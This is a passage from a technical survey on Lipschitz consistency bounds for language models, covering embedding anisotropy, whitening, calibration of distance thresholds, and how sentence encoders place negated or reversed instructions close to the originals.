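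*Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* directly tests the effect of a wrong similarity relation by training a classifier of toxic comments to treat listed pairs of comments alike. With about 100,000 mostly sensible pairs, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on toxic and on harmless comments) was 85.9%. When the researchers added 10,000 pairs that each matched a toxic comment with a harmless one, balanced accuracy fell to 71.1% on average, with large differences between training runs. Measuring only consistency would not have revealed this problem, because the share of genuinely similar test pairs that got equal labels rose from 96.5% to 97.8%.

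Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing an aligned distance, one with no such errors, is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Given an aligned distance and one labelled example of each class, we could label every new input correctly by giving it the label of the nearest example. For questions to a chatbot, an aligned distance would amount to knowing the answers. The graded bound requires much less than alignment. Texts with different right outputs must be far enough apart, in proportion to how much those outputs differ, but questions with the answer "yes" don't all have to be near each other. A distance can meet this requirement without containing the answers.

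Such a distance still has to depend on the task. *Human-Guided Fair Classification for Natural Language Processing* gives the example of two biographies that differ only in gender, which count as similar for recruiting but perhaps not for a dating site. The researchers therefore asked people which pairs of comments should be treated equally and trained a model to predict their judgements. The best version reached a balanced accuracy of 66.7%, where guessing gives 50%.

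In a side experiment with artificial labels, the same researchers compared ways of building the predictor. A BERT model that read both sentences together reached 86.7%. A linear model that saw only the difference between separately computed features reached 67.8%, and a bilinear model, the form behind some learned distances, reached 50.7%. The training was brief, and RoBERTa did badly even when it read both sentences, so these results are weak evidence about sentence encoders. If the pattern holds, a model would have to read the two sentences together to give a reliable similarity score, as BERT did before Sentence-BERT. That would again require BERT's heavier computation, and the score would not be guaranteed to obey the triangle inequality.

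## Measurements of embedding distances: anisotropy and scale

A value of L means little unless we know how far apart the sentence encoder typically places sentences. If unrelated sentences typically have a cosine similarity of 0.9, their embedding distance is about 0.45. With L = 1, the answers to a question about tax and a question about fish can then differ by at most 0.45 in total variation. If unrelated sentences have a cosine similarity of 0, their distance is about 1.41, and L = 1 places no constraint on the answers because total variation is never more than 1.

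### How close unrelated sentences are

The common way to measure anisotropy is to sample texts at random and average the cosine similarity over all pairs. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) did this for seven models in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, because anisotropy can distort WEAT, a popular test for social bias in embeddings. They drew 2,000 vectors at random from WikiText-103, using single words for GloVe and word2vec, which store one fixed vector per word, and whole sentences for the other models. GPT-2 had a mean cosine of 0.997 with a standard deviation of 0.003, so nearly all its vectors point in almost the same direction. A version of BERT retrained contrastively without human labels had a mean of 0.386.

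Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, measured 19 encoders, including several that developers use for search, on sentences from seven datasets. The newest encoders date from 2024.

The table converts some of these mean cosines into typical distances between unrelated texts. The average squared distance between unit vectors is 2(1 − mean cosine), and the table lists its square root.

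| Encoder | Mean cosine of random pairs | Typical distance | L above which that distance is unrestricted | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.997 | 0.08 | 13 | Ono and colleagues |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 | 0.30 | 3.3 | Ono and colleagues |
| BERT | 0.821 | 0.60 | 1.7 | Ono and colleagues |
| E5-large | 0.696 | 0.78 | 1.3 | Parupudi |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.415 | 1.08 | 0.92 | Parupudi |
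| BERT, retrained contrastively | 0.386 | 1.11 | 0.90 | Ono and colleagues |
| BGE-large | 0.308 | 1.18 | 0.85 | Parupudi |
| GloVe (words) | 0.192 | 1.27 | 0.79 | Ono and colleagues |
| all-MiniLM-L6 | 0.018 | 1.40 | 0.71 | Parupudi |

GPT-2, RoBERTa and BERT are language models whose internal vectors people sometimes reuse as embeddings. With GPT-2 as the encoder and L = 1, a chatbot would have to give almost the same distribution of answers to every question. Encoders built for comparing sentences also differ a lot. At L = 1, the bound with E5-large limits the total variation for a typical unrelated pair to 0.78, while the bound with all-MiniLM-L6 sets no limit.

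The mean cosine also depends on the texts. Parupudi found 0.549 for a BERT model and Ono and colleagues found 0.821, which correspond to typical distances of 0.95 and 0.60. The two studies used different sentences and possibly different versions of BERT. Anyone who uses such a figure to set L should measure it on texts like those the language model will receive.

### A common shift and a few dominant directions

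A set of vectors is isotropic if it varies equally in every direction, with no correlation between directions. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, object that the mean cosine doesn't measure isotropy. The average cosine over all pairs of unit vectors equals the squared length of their average vector, so it depends on where the centre of the cloud lies, not on its shape. A round cloud far from the origin has a mean cosine near 1, while a long thin cloud centred on the origin has a mean cosine of about 0, even though almost all its variation is in one direction.

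They prefer IsoScore, which uses the covariance matrix, the table of how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ of this matrix are the variances along the cloud's n principal directions. The published formula has several normalising steps, but it simplifies to

IsoScore = (k − 1) / (n − 1), where k = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ².

The number k is roughly the number of directions along which the cloud varies substantially. For three directions with variances 4, 1 and 1, k is 36/18 = 2 and IsoScore is 0.5. If all variances are equal, k = n and IsoScore is 1. In Parupudi's measurements, GPT-2's embeddings vary mainly along about 2 of their 768 dimensions and have an IsoScore of 0.002, while those of all-MiniLM-L6 have an IsoScore of 0.370.

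IsoScore is accurate only with a large sample. Rudman and Eickhoff drew points from a 768-dimensional distribution with a known IsoScore of 0.86 and found that the estimate was too low unless they used many more than 768 points. Their corrected version, IsoScore*, mixes the sample's covariance matrix with one from a larger sample.

Models with similar IsoScores can have different mean cosines. E5-large and BGE-large have IsoScores of 0.118 and 0.124, but mean cosines of 0.696 and 0.308. Their embedding clouds are about equally round, but the E5-large cloud is centred further from the origin.

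For the Lipschitz bound, the mean cosine is still worth knowing, because it sets the scale of the distances. Suppose every embedding is a fixed shared part plus a part that depends on the sentence:

e(x) = √c · m + √(1 − c) · w(x).

Suppose the embedding of a sentence x is √c m + √(1 − c) w(x), where m is a unit vector common to all sentences and w(x) is a unit vector at right angles to it. If the vectors w(x) average to zero, the mean cosine is c. The shared part cancels in any subtraction, so the distance between two sentences is √(1 − c) times the distance between w(x) and w(x'). A Lipschitz constant L for the vectors w(x) therefore becomes L/√(1 − c) for the embeddings, and the bound stays the same. With c = 0.696, as for E5-large, a constant of 0.5 becomes 0.91. The ratio between the distance of a paraphrase and that of a reversal does not change.

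A dominant direction is a more serious problem, because it changes which pairs are close. Suppose a centred cloud of embeddings has standard deviation 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) lie on opposite sides of the cloud along the second axis, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 because their first coordinates are so much larger. Scaled to unit length, they are only about 0.2 apart, so if the right outputs for the two sentences differ by 0.5, the model needs L of at least 2.5. No single rescaling of L corrects this, because pairs that differ along the first axis are already far apart.

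### Whitening

Whitening gives every direction the same variance. Ono and colleagues use a form called ZCA whitening, which works as follows:

1. Embed a large sample of texts, compute the average vector μ, and subtract it from every embedding.
2. Compute the covariance matrix Σ of the centred vectors.
3. Factor it as Σ = UΛUᵀ. The columns of U are the principal directions, and the diagonal matrix Λ holds the variance along each.
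4. Replace each embedding x by z = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ(x − μ). Reading from the right, this rotates the centred vector onto the principal directions, divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, and rotates back.

The new covariance matrix is the old one multiplied on both sides by UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ. Because UᵀU is the identity matrix, the product reduces to UΛ^(−1/2)ΛΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ, which is also the identity, so every direction has variance 1. PCA whitening leaves out the final rotation. Rotations preserve distances, so both forms of whitening give the same Lipschitz bound.

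In the example, whitening divides the first coordinate by 10 and turns the pair into (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is now 0 and their distance 1.41, so the same difference in outputs requires an L of only 0.35. But the distance between (10, 1) and (−10, 1), which differ along the dominant axis, falls from 1.99 to 1.41, so whitening raises the L that this pair requires for a given difference in outputs.

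Ono and colleagues estimated μ and Σ from up to 100,000 texts and added 0.001 to each variance to avoid dividing by nearly zero. After whitening, the mean cosine was between 0.001 and 0.040 for all seven models. A typical unrelated pair is then about 1.4 apart under each model, so a given value of L has the same effect on unrelated pairs whichever encoder we choose.

Similarity judgements improved for some models and worsened for others. The table gives the Spearman correlation between cosine similarity and human ratings, which is 1 when the two rank all pairs in the same order.

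| Model | Word pairs, before | Word pairs, after | Sentence pairs, before | Sentence pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.263 | 0.620 | 0.428 | 0.596 |
| RoBERTa | 0.446 | 0.559 | 0.650 | 0.648 |
| BERT | 0.560 | 0.658 | 0.633 | 0.578 |
| BERT, retrained contrastively | 0.718 | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.786 |
| RoBERTa, retrained contrastively | 0.536 | 0.532 | 0.845 | 0.811 |

Of these five models, only GPT-2 gained in the sentence columns, which are the ones that matter for the bound. Ono and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia text may differ too much from the contrastive models' training data. Whitening also scales up directions with very little variance, which pushes paraphrases apart if those directions hold mostly noise.

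Forooghi, Sadeghi and Lu (2024), in *Whitening Not Recommended for Classification Tasks in LLMs*, found that whitening did more harm. They trained simple classifiers on the embeddings of eight models, for seven tasks such as telling positive from negative reviews. Whitening lowered accuracy in 55 of the 56 combinations of model and task. Average accuracy fell from 79.5% to 76.3% for BERT, from 84.5% to 77.3% for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and from 81.5% to 66.2% for LLaMA.

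Whitening can be undone, so it removes no information, and the best possible linear classifier is equally good before and after. The loss in accuracy must therefore come from learning with limited data. Errors in estimating the covariance may contribute. LLaMA's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, and its accuracy fell from 90.4% to 60.8% on a dataset of 3,777 reviews, which is too few to estimate the variance in that many directions. On similarity tasks, Forooghi and colleagues found that whitening helped plain BERT and LLaMA but hurt OpenAI's encoder, and they conjecture that it works only for models that have not been fine-tuned.

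Rudman and Eickhoff give another reason not to treat isotropy as a goal in itself. They fine-tuned three language models on nine tasks with a penalty that pushed the internal vectors towards more or less isotropy, and less isotropy gave better results on most tasks. However, task performance is weak evidence about whether distances between a model's vectors follow meaning.

For an encoder trained to compare sentences, the evidence favours leaving the embedding directions unchanged and adjusting L. Whitening is worth trying on the raw vectors of a plain language model, but a sentence encoder is usually a better choice.

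### Whether cosine similarity means anything

When we rescale L, we assume that the distances carry information about meaning. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows that for some models they can be arbitrary. Its example is a recommender system that learns a vector for each user and each film, and predicts from the dot product of the two whether the user will watch the film. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with cosine 0. If we multiply the first coordinate of every film by 3 and divide the first coordinate of every user by 3, all the dot products and predictions stay the same, but the two films now have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), with cosine 0.8.

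Whether training determines the cosines depends on the penalty that keeps the numbers small. If the penalty applies to the product of the two sets of vectors, every such rescaling is an equally good solution, including one in which each film has a cosine of 0 with every other film. If the penalty applies to each set separately, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosines. Steck and colleagues expect similar or worse problems in deep networks, but their proof covers only linear models.

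Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, accepts the result but attributes it to the training. If training forces every vector to length 1, as contrastive training of sentence encoders commonly does, the vectors can no longer be rescaled arbitrarily, because that would change their lengths. Scaling vectors to length 1 only after training does not fix the problem, because the arbitrary rescaling has already changed their angles.

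The proof has a gap because it assumes that stretching some coordinates and shrinking others must change some vector's length, when the two effects can cancel. For example, the vectors (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 have length 1 and cosine 0. If we multiply the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5, both vectors still have length 1, but their cosine is 0.5. This requires a special arrangement of vectors, which is unlikely among the embeddings of thousands of varied sentences, so the practical claim probably holds.

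Even so, a unique answer for one encoder may differ from the answer for another. E5-large and all-MiniLM-L6 were both trained for use with cosine similarity, but random pairs score 0.696 with E5-large and 0.018 with all-MiniLM-L6.

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, extends the objection to the internal vectors of any neural network. If a layer passes a vector h to a weight matrix W, then for any invertible matrix D, replacing h by Dh and W by WD⁻¹ leaves the output Wh unchanged. Distances between internal vectors therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. Cain tested this on small image classifiers. In a network that classifies handwritten digits, one such change altered the cosine between two images' vectors by 0.13 on average. In another network, a change that stretched one direction 20 times as much as another gave 37% of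 the images a different nearest neighbour without changing any prediction.

This objection applies to the next-word theorem in the previous section, which measures the distance between two contexts in the model's own last layer. Replacing f_c by Df_c and adjusting the word vectors to match does not change the model's probabilities, but it generally changes the theorem's bound. The objection is weaker for a separate sentence encoder. Its embedding is the final output, so no later layer can undo a change of coordinates, and a different D gives a different encoder.

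Cain proposes whitening as a standard choice of coordinates. This is useful because whitening yields the same distances whatever D is applied first. But the distances still depend on the sample of texts, and the evidence on sentence similarity doesn't suggest that whitened coordinates track meaning better in general.

Parupudi compared 19 ways of scoring two vectors on 19 encoders, checking each against human labels. The study grouped the encoders by the share of total variance in their single most variable coordinate. In the ten encoders where this share was below 1%, the best alternative beat cosine by a negligible 0.001 in Spearman correlation. In the other nine, where cosine averaged only 0.324, scores based on the rank order of the coordinates or on absolute differences did better by up to about 0.05 on average.

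To test whether the dominant directions caused cosine's weaker performance, Parupudi removed the ten largest principal directions from each encoder. For the nine crowded encoders, cosine's correlation rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and the alternatives' advantage over cosine fell by 87%. Removing ten random directions cut that advantage by only 10%. For the ten well-spread encoders, removing the top directions lowered cosine's correlation by 0.014. The Euclidean distance between unit vectors ranks pairs exactly as cosine does, so these results also apply to the embedding distance in the bound. A developer who has to use a crowded encoder could use the Manhattan distance, the sum of absolute differences between coordinates, which is also a metric.

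Training a model on cosine similarity does not guarantee that its embeddings are well spread. E5-Mistral-7B was trained this way, but it was one of the nine models with crowded embeddings, and 2.6% of its variance was in one coordinate.

Distance can also be a poor measure of similarity in meaning when embeddings are well spread. The ten well-spread encoders reached an average correlation of 0.857 on a standard set of sentence pairs with graded similarity ratings. They reached only 0.236 on PAWS, a set of pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning because of word order. None of the five alternatives that helped the crowded encoders improved the PAWS result. The problem is in the embeddings, so rescaling L cannot fix it.

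### Setting L and the radius

Because encoders have different scales, a rule such as "L = 1" or "treat sentences within 0.3 as similar" means something different for each one. *Is Fairness Truly Fair?* (Ding, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how strongly the choice of scale can affect the outcome of an audit. It uses models that predict several things at once from hospital records or images, and compares pairs of predictions in the style of a Lipschitz fairness test. The test accepts a pair if the predictions differ by at most a tolerance δ, which corresponds to L times the distance in the bound. The score is the average amount by which differences exceed δ, so lower is better.

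Researchers often compute δ from the distances between the tested model's own internal vectors. A model that spreads these vectors out then gets a larger δ and a better score, even if its predictions are no more consistent. Ding and colleagues call this threshold confounding. On one set of hospital records, four training methods produced values of δ from 0.275 to 0.416. The score, where lower is better, depends strongly on δ. The same ordinarily trained models scored 0.321 with δ = 0.15, 0.227 with δ = 0.275 and 0.119 with δ = 0.45.

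On a second set of records, the method that ranked last of seven under the models' own tolerances ranked first under a shared one. Ding and colleagues prove that two methods keep their order if the gap between their scores under the shared tolerance exceeds the sum of their shifts in tolerance, because changing the tolerance δ by some amount changes a score by at most that amount. In the first set of records, two of the methods scored 0.193 and 0.231, a gap of about 0.04. Their own tolerances were about 0.09 and 0.12 above the shared value, which sum to about 0.21, so the theorem does not guarantee their order.

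The Lipschitz bound on a language model avoids one form of this problem because the encoder e is separate from the model f, so f can't rescale the distances used to evaluate it. The problem returns if the auditor uses f's internal vectors, or if two audits use different encoders with the same L. Operators of semantic caches, which reuse a stored answer when a new question is close enough to an old one, have to set the same kind of threshold.

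Ding and colleagues set the tolerance once, from reference data, and apply it to every method. For images, they use the 50th and 75th percentiles of a reference distribution. We set a radius for text in the same way, by choosing the share of reference pairs it should cover and finding the corresponding distance for each encoder.

Their appendix gives a version with a guarantee, called split-conformal calibration. Given the distances of n reference pairs and a chosen failure rate α, the radius r is the k-th smallest distance, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If a new pair comes from the same source as the reference pairs, the chance that its distance exceeds r is at most α. For example, with 199 pairs of paraphrases and α = 0.05, r is the 190th smallest distance. The guarantee depends only on how the new pair's distance ranks among the reference distances, so it holds for any encoder.

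We can then set L from the largest output change we would accept between paraphrases. Suppose this is 0.2, and r is 0.15 for a crowded encoder and 0.5 for a well-spread one. Then L = 0.2/r is 1.33 for the crowded encoder and 0.4 for the well-spread one. Both bounds keep the output change below 0.2 for about 95% of paraphrases, though the constants differ by a factor of more than three.

The guarantee covers only new pairs that resemble the reference pairs. A radius set on edited paraphrases may be too small for the questions people type into a chatbot, and the guarantee does not hold for a user who searches for unusual wordings. Setting the radius this way also matches the encoders at only one point on the distance scale. Two encoders whose radii each cover 95% of paraphrases can still differ in which other sentences fall inside.

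Calibrating the bound over all pairs on unrelated sentences as well as paraphrases limits L from both sides. L must be at least 1/u to leave a typical unrelated pair at distance u unrestricted, and at most 0.2/r to hold paraphrases at distance r to a change in behaviour of 0.2. Both are possible only if r ≤ 0.2u, so paraphrases must be at least five times closer together than unrelated sentences. This requires a cosine similarity between paraphrases of at least 0.96 for all-MiniLM-L6 and at least 0.988 for E5-large.

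If an encoder can't meet this condition, the developer can fall back on a bound that applies only within the radius r. But the calibration uses only paraphrases, so it doesn't show how many pairs inside r need different answers.

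## Controlled experiments on negation and other small edits that reverse meaning

A radius calibrated on paraphrases is likely to contain reversals too, because people usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two but replace most of the words when they paraphrase it.

Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, measured how much wording an instruction shares with its reversal and with a rewrite that keeps its meaning. One instruction reads "Withhold the study drug from any participant who reports chest tightness", and its reversal replaces "Withhold" with "Administer". The two sentences share 10 of their 12 distinct words, a Jaccard overlap of 0.83. The rewording "Do not give trial medication to people with a tight chest" means the same thing as the original but shares only 1 of 21 distinct words with it, an overlap of 0.05. Across Frias's test pairs, the average overlap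 with the original was about 0.72 for natural reversals and about 0.06 for full rewrites.

An encoder that only counted shared words would therefore put the reversal close and the rewording far away. Transformer encoders do more than count words, but their training pushes them in the same direction. They learn a word's meaning from the words around it (Truong, Verspoor and colleagues, 2025, *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*), and "withhold" and "administer" both appear near "drug" and "dose".

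### A proof for older ways of turning text into vectors

For some methods that predate transformer encoders, it is a theorem that such pairs lie close together. Catellier, Vaiter and Garreau (2023), in *On the Robustness of Text Vectorizers*, compared texts of equal length by the number k of positions at which their words differ, known as the Hamming distance. They proved a limit of the form

‖e(x) − e(x')‖ ≤ C · k

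for TF-IDF, which counts words and gives rare ones more weight, and for doc2vec, which learns a document's vector by predicting its missing words. For plain TF-IDF, the constant C is 4mv/T, where T is the number of words in the text, m is the count of its most repeated word and v is the largest weight of any word. For TF-IDF vectors scaled to length 1, they proved a limit that grows with √k instead of k, as long as the number of changed words is small. When they replaced five random words in film reviews, the distance shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√T.

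A Lipschitz bound on the encoder limits how far a small edit can move the embedding, which makes the bound on the language model's behaviour harder to use. Correct answers require L ≥ D/d, so a cap on the embedding distance d raises the minimum L when an edit reverses the right answer. Under scaled TF-IDF, if changing one word reverses the right answer in a text of 20 words, the same change in a text of 2,000 words could need an L about ten times as large. Catellier and colleagues acknowledge that changing one word can flip the meaning of a text, and that a method sensitive to meaning should register this.

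The proof covers only the replacement of words, so it applies to swapping "withhold" and "administer" but not to inserting "not", which makes the text longer. It also doesn't cover the transformer encoders that developers use today, so for those we have to rely on measurements.

### Negation in current encoders

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight encoders trained for many tasks at once on STSB, a standard set of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings, rescaled to 0–1. For each pair, a program negated the first sentence, turning "The horse is white" into "The horse is not white". Cao then checked whether each encoder placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to the second sentence in the pair.

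When people had rated a sentence's partner below 0.2 for similarity, the encoders placed the negation closer to the sentence than the partner in 99% of cases. That is defensible, because the negation is at least about the same subject. The negation was closer about half of the time for partners rated between 0.6 and 0.8, and in 23% of cases on average for partners rated above 0.8, which are near-paraphrases. The error rate on these near-paraphrases ranged from 16% for mxbai-embed-large, the best of the eight encoders, to 27% for e5-base, the worst.

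One of Cao's examples pairs "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity". People rated this pair 0.96. The table shows Cao's cosine similarities converted to embedding distances and what they imply for the Lipschitz bound.

| Encoder | Distance to the paraphrase | Distance to the negation | L that allows opposite answers to the negation | Output change this L allows for the paraphrase |
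|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base | 0.60 | 0.35 | 2.9 | 1.73 |
| bge-base | 0.49 | 0.28 | 3.5 | 1.73 |
| bge-large | 0.47 | 0.35 | 2.9 | 1.35 |
| e5-large | 0.37 | 0.28 | 3.5 | 1.32 |
| mxbai-embed-large | 0.47 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 1.25 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 3.2 | 1.00 |

No value in the last column is below 1, so the bound is vacuous for the paraphrase in every row. The example is somewhat unfair to the encoders, because "may help" and "may not help" can both be true, so the right answers might differ by less than 1. If they differ by 0.5, the last two columns halve. The bound on the paraphrase's output change then ranges from 0.50 to 0.87 across the rows, which is still very loose for two sentences that people consider almost equivalent.

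Cao also used SemAntoNeg, a harder test that combines negations with antonyms. An encoder should place "not bad" close to "good" and keep "not good" away from both. It has to pick the paraphrase from three candidates, so guessing scores 33%. The eight encoders averaged 59%, and two older sentence encoders averaged 33%. A much larger encoder, gte-Qwen2-7B, reached 82%, but another encoder of the same size did no better than the eight.

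*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (Petcu, Bhargav and colleagues, 2025) sorts negations into types: words such as "not" and "none", exclusions such as "besides", prefixes and suffixes such as "un-" and "-less", words with a negative meaning such as "refuse", and pairs of antonyms. Its test set has about 3,000 items, written by a language model, that cover all the types. Each item has two queries that differ only in a negation, and one matching document for each query. A search model passes if it ranks the right document first for both queries, which guessing achieves 25% of the time.

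Of the 20 models tested, nearly all those that embed the query and the document separately did badly on every type of negation. The exception was Sentence-T5, which was trained to judge similarity between sentences. Most cross-encoders, which read the query and the document together, did well. Humans scored only about 66%, so some items are probably faulty, but the faults affect both groups of models and can't easily explain the gap between them. A cross-encoder produces no vector for a single sentence, so it can't supply the embedding distance that the Lipschitz bound needs.

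The taxonomy also shows that a good score on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In ExcluIR, a benchmark of search queries, 82% of the items are exclusions, while most items in NevIR, another such benchmark, use plain "not", affixes or negative words.

Newer encoders do not seem to have solved the problem. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model edit documents that support a claim so that they supported the opposite. For example, a passage stating that a child's white blood cell count will return to normal became one stating that the count often remains elevated. They produced about 63,000 pairs of documents this way and compared the scores that a search model gave the two versions for the same query.

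When the edit changed less than 2% of the characters, BM25, a decades-old formula based on shared words, scored the original higher than the edited version in 84% of pairs. Qwen3-Embedding-8B did so in 58% and a recent Jina encoder in 56%, where 50% would mean no systematic difference. BM25's advantage probably comes from edits that removed query words, since the formula does not model negation.

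This evidence is less direct than Cao's. Two documents can be equally far from a query and still far from each other, so similar scores don't prove that the encoder places the two versions close together. The edits also didn't always work. Two people checked 120 pairs, and one judged that 88% of the edited documents no longer supported the original claim, while the other put the figure at 58%.

### Separating negation from word overlap

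Cao's comparison changes both meaning and word overlap. The negated sentence means the opposite of the original but keeps nearly all its words, while the paraphrase keeps fewer. An encoder could fail the test because it can't represent negation, or because it gives a lot of weight to shared words. Frias designed an experiment to tell these two explanations apart.

The experiment starts from 20 original sentences, 10 for each of two tasks. In one task, the question is whether two sentences state the same hypothesis. In the other, it is whether a rewritten instruction still imposes the same constraint. Each original has four variants, which gives 80 pairs in total:

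| | Many shared words | Few shared words |
|---|---|---|
| **Same decision** | Paraphrase that keeps most of the wording | Restatement in fresh words |
| **Opposite decision** | Small edit that reverses the meaning | Reversal in fresh words |

Frias balanced the word overlap of the same-decision and opposite-decision variants for each original sentence, without looking at any encoder's output. A first set that Frias wrote by hand failed the check because the average overlap within one column was 0.72 for one group and 0.52 for the other.

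Nine configurations of seven encoders then scored every pair. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen pair with the same decision gets a higher cosine similarity than a randomly chosen pair with opposite decisions. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every reversal scored higher than every faithful rewrite.

Frias first compared only two cells of the table, the small edits that reverse the meaning and the restatements in fresh words, to imitate how people naturally write test cases. The AUROC was 0.000 in 13 of the 18 combinations of configuration and task, and at most 0.040 in the others. An AUROC of 0 is the worst possible result for the Lipschitz bound, because every reversal is then closer to its original than any restatement is to its own. Any L that permits opposite answers to even one of the reversals is therefore vacuous for all the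 restatements.

Frias used all four cells and compared only pairs with similar word overlap, which gave AUROCs from 0.440 to 0.815, with about half of the configurations above 0.73. Frias also compared reversals and paraphrases that each shared about 72% of their words with the original. On this test, the two strongest encoders, bge and mxbai, reached 0.90 on the hypothesis task and about 0.80 on the constraint task. So these encoders represent the reversal, and the score of 0.000 came from the choice of test pairs.

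The encoders still responded strongly to wording. Cosine similarity almost perfectly separated pairs that shared many words from pairs that shared few, with an AUROC between 0.975 and 1.000 for all nine configurations. Frias partly attributes this to the test pairs, which were built to differ greatly in word overlap. With a smaller difference, the AUROC was between 0.62 and 0.93.

Word overlap also misled Frias. An early version of the study reported that reversing a sentence's meaning moved its embedding less than restating it in all 180 comparisons, by a factor of 2.6 to 10.3. But the reversals had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original sentences, while the restatements had 0.06. With overlap held constant, the reversal moved the embedding more than the restatement in 29 of 36 comparisons. Frias withdrew the claim that the ratio reflects the encoders' insensitivity to reversed meaning,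 but kept the figures because the sentences that such software receives have the same imbalance in overlap.

The unbalanced comparison is the relevant one for a Lipschitz bound, because a single L has to hold for all pairs, including small edits that reverse the meaning and restatements in entirely new words. A developer could use the balanced result by limiting the bound to rewordings that keep most of the words. But an AUROC of 0.90 still means that one in ten comparisons gives the wrong order, and the reversal closest to its original in embedding distance sets the required L.

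Frias also looked for a similarity threshold that would work at every level of word overlap. The best thresholds for pairs with many shared words and pairs with few differed by 0.11 to 0.56 in cosine similarity, with a median of 0.26. A user can't tell from an encoder's score alone which threshold applies.

Choosing another function of the distance would not solve this either. One program in the audit projected embeddings into hyperbolic space, a curved geometry, and used the distances there. Frias proved that for vectors of length 1, hyperbolic distance increases with Euclidean distance, so it ranks all pairs in the same order. The same reasoning applies to any bound of the form D ≤ g(d) with g increasing. If a reversal is closer to the original sentence than a paraphrase is, any g that allows opposite answers for the reversal also allows them for the paraphrase.

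### Thresholds in shipped software

Developers already use embedding distances to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Frias surveyed such checks, most of them in software for AI agents. A keyword search found 36 candidate places in code. Frias read 11 of them, and 9 compared a cosine similarity with a fixed threshold. The thresholds ranged from 0.30 to 0.95. The sample is too small and unsystematic to show how common the practice is, but it shows that developers disagree widely about the right threshold.

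| Where the threshold comes from | Cosine similarity | Embedding distance |
|---|---|---|
| Code that controls an agent's memory | 0.30 and 0.40 | 1.18 and 1.10 |
| A "drift guard" that checks rewritten instructions | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| An answer grader in LlamaIndex, a software framework, and the default of a cache | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| A software vendor's recommended limit for drift | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| A filter for redundant documents in LangChain, another framework | 0.95 | 0.32 |

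The "administer" and "withhold" versions of the drug instruction had a cosine similarity of 0.9608. That corresponds to a distance of 0.28, so they count as the same text under every threshold in the table.

Frias tested all the thresholds except the drift guard's on the 80 balanced pairs, with each configuration and task. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on same-decision and opposite-decision pairs, was between 0.45 and 0.70 with a median of 0.525, barely better than chance. On the same pairs, the answer grader accepted between 43% and 85% of wrong answers, depending on the encoder. When two documents disagreed, the redundancy filter dropped one of them 20% to 90% of the time. None of the four software test suites Frias examined had a test case with two similarly worded texts that call for different decisions.

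Frias examined the drift guard in more detail because it was part of a working system. The guard compares an instruction with a rewritten version and raises an alarm if their cosine similarity falls below 0.60. Frias gave it 56 edits that broke the meaning of an instruction and 15 faithful rewrites. About half of the edits and 10 of the rewrites came from a separate session without access to the rest of the project. The guard raised no alarms. Similarities ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997 for the meaning-breaking edits and from 0.869 to 0.993 for the faithful rewrites. Even the best possible threshold gave a balanced accuracy of only 0.57 on the first set of edits and 0.55 on the second.

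The AUROC values below show how well the guard's similarity score separated each type of edit from the faithful rewrites.

| Type of edit | First set | Separate session |
|---|---|---|
| Weakening an obligation ("must" to "should") | 0.000 | 0.125 |
| Changing a quantity or unit | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| Negating the instruction | 0.433 | 0.442 |
| Deleting a constraint | 0.480 | 0.467 |

The guard performed at about chance on negation and much worse on changed numbers and weakened obligations. Testing an encoder only on "not" would miss these failures. The closest edit had a similarity of 0.9997 to its original, a distance of 0.024. If the two texts called for entirely different answers, a model would need L of at least 41 to answer both correctly. Even if the right outputs differed by only 0.2, L would have to be at least 8.

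Frias's evidence has limits. Each cell of the balanced design has only 10 pairs, so the confidence intervals for most individual comparisons include chance. One language model under one operator generated the pairs, one annotator labelled them, and nearly all are short instructions about software or medicine. The separate session was an isolated AI session, not an independent person, and AI agents also did the critical review of the claims. Findings that hold across several encoders are more reliable than any individual number, and another group should repeat the experiment with more pairs and annotators.

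### The drug instruction under a Lipschitz bound

Suppose a hospital gives a chatbot one of the two drug instructions, and a nurse then asks whether to give the drug to a participant with chest tightness. The correct answer is "no" under "withhold" and "yes" under "administer", so the total variation distance between the correct output distributions is 1, while the embeddings of the two instructions are 0.28 apart.

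With L = 1, the outputs may differ by at most 0.28, so a chatbot that satisfies the bound can't reliably answer correctly under both instructions. If it answers "no" 95% of the time under "withhold", it must answer "no" at least 67% of the time under "administer". Its average accuracy over the two instructions can't exceed 64%.

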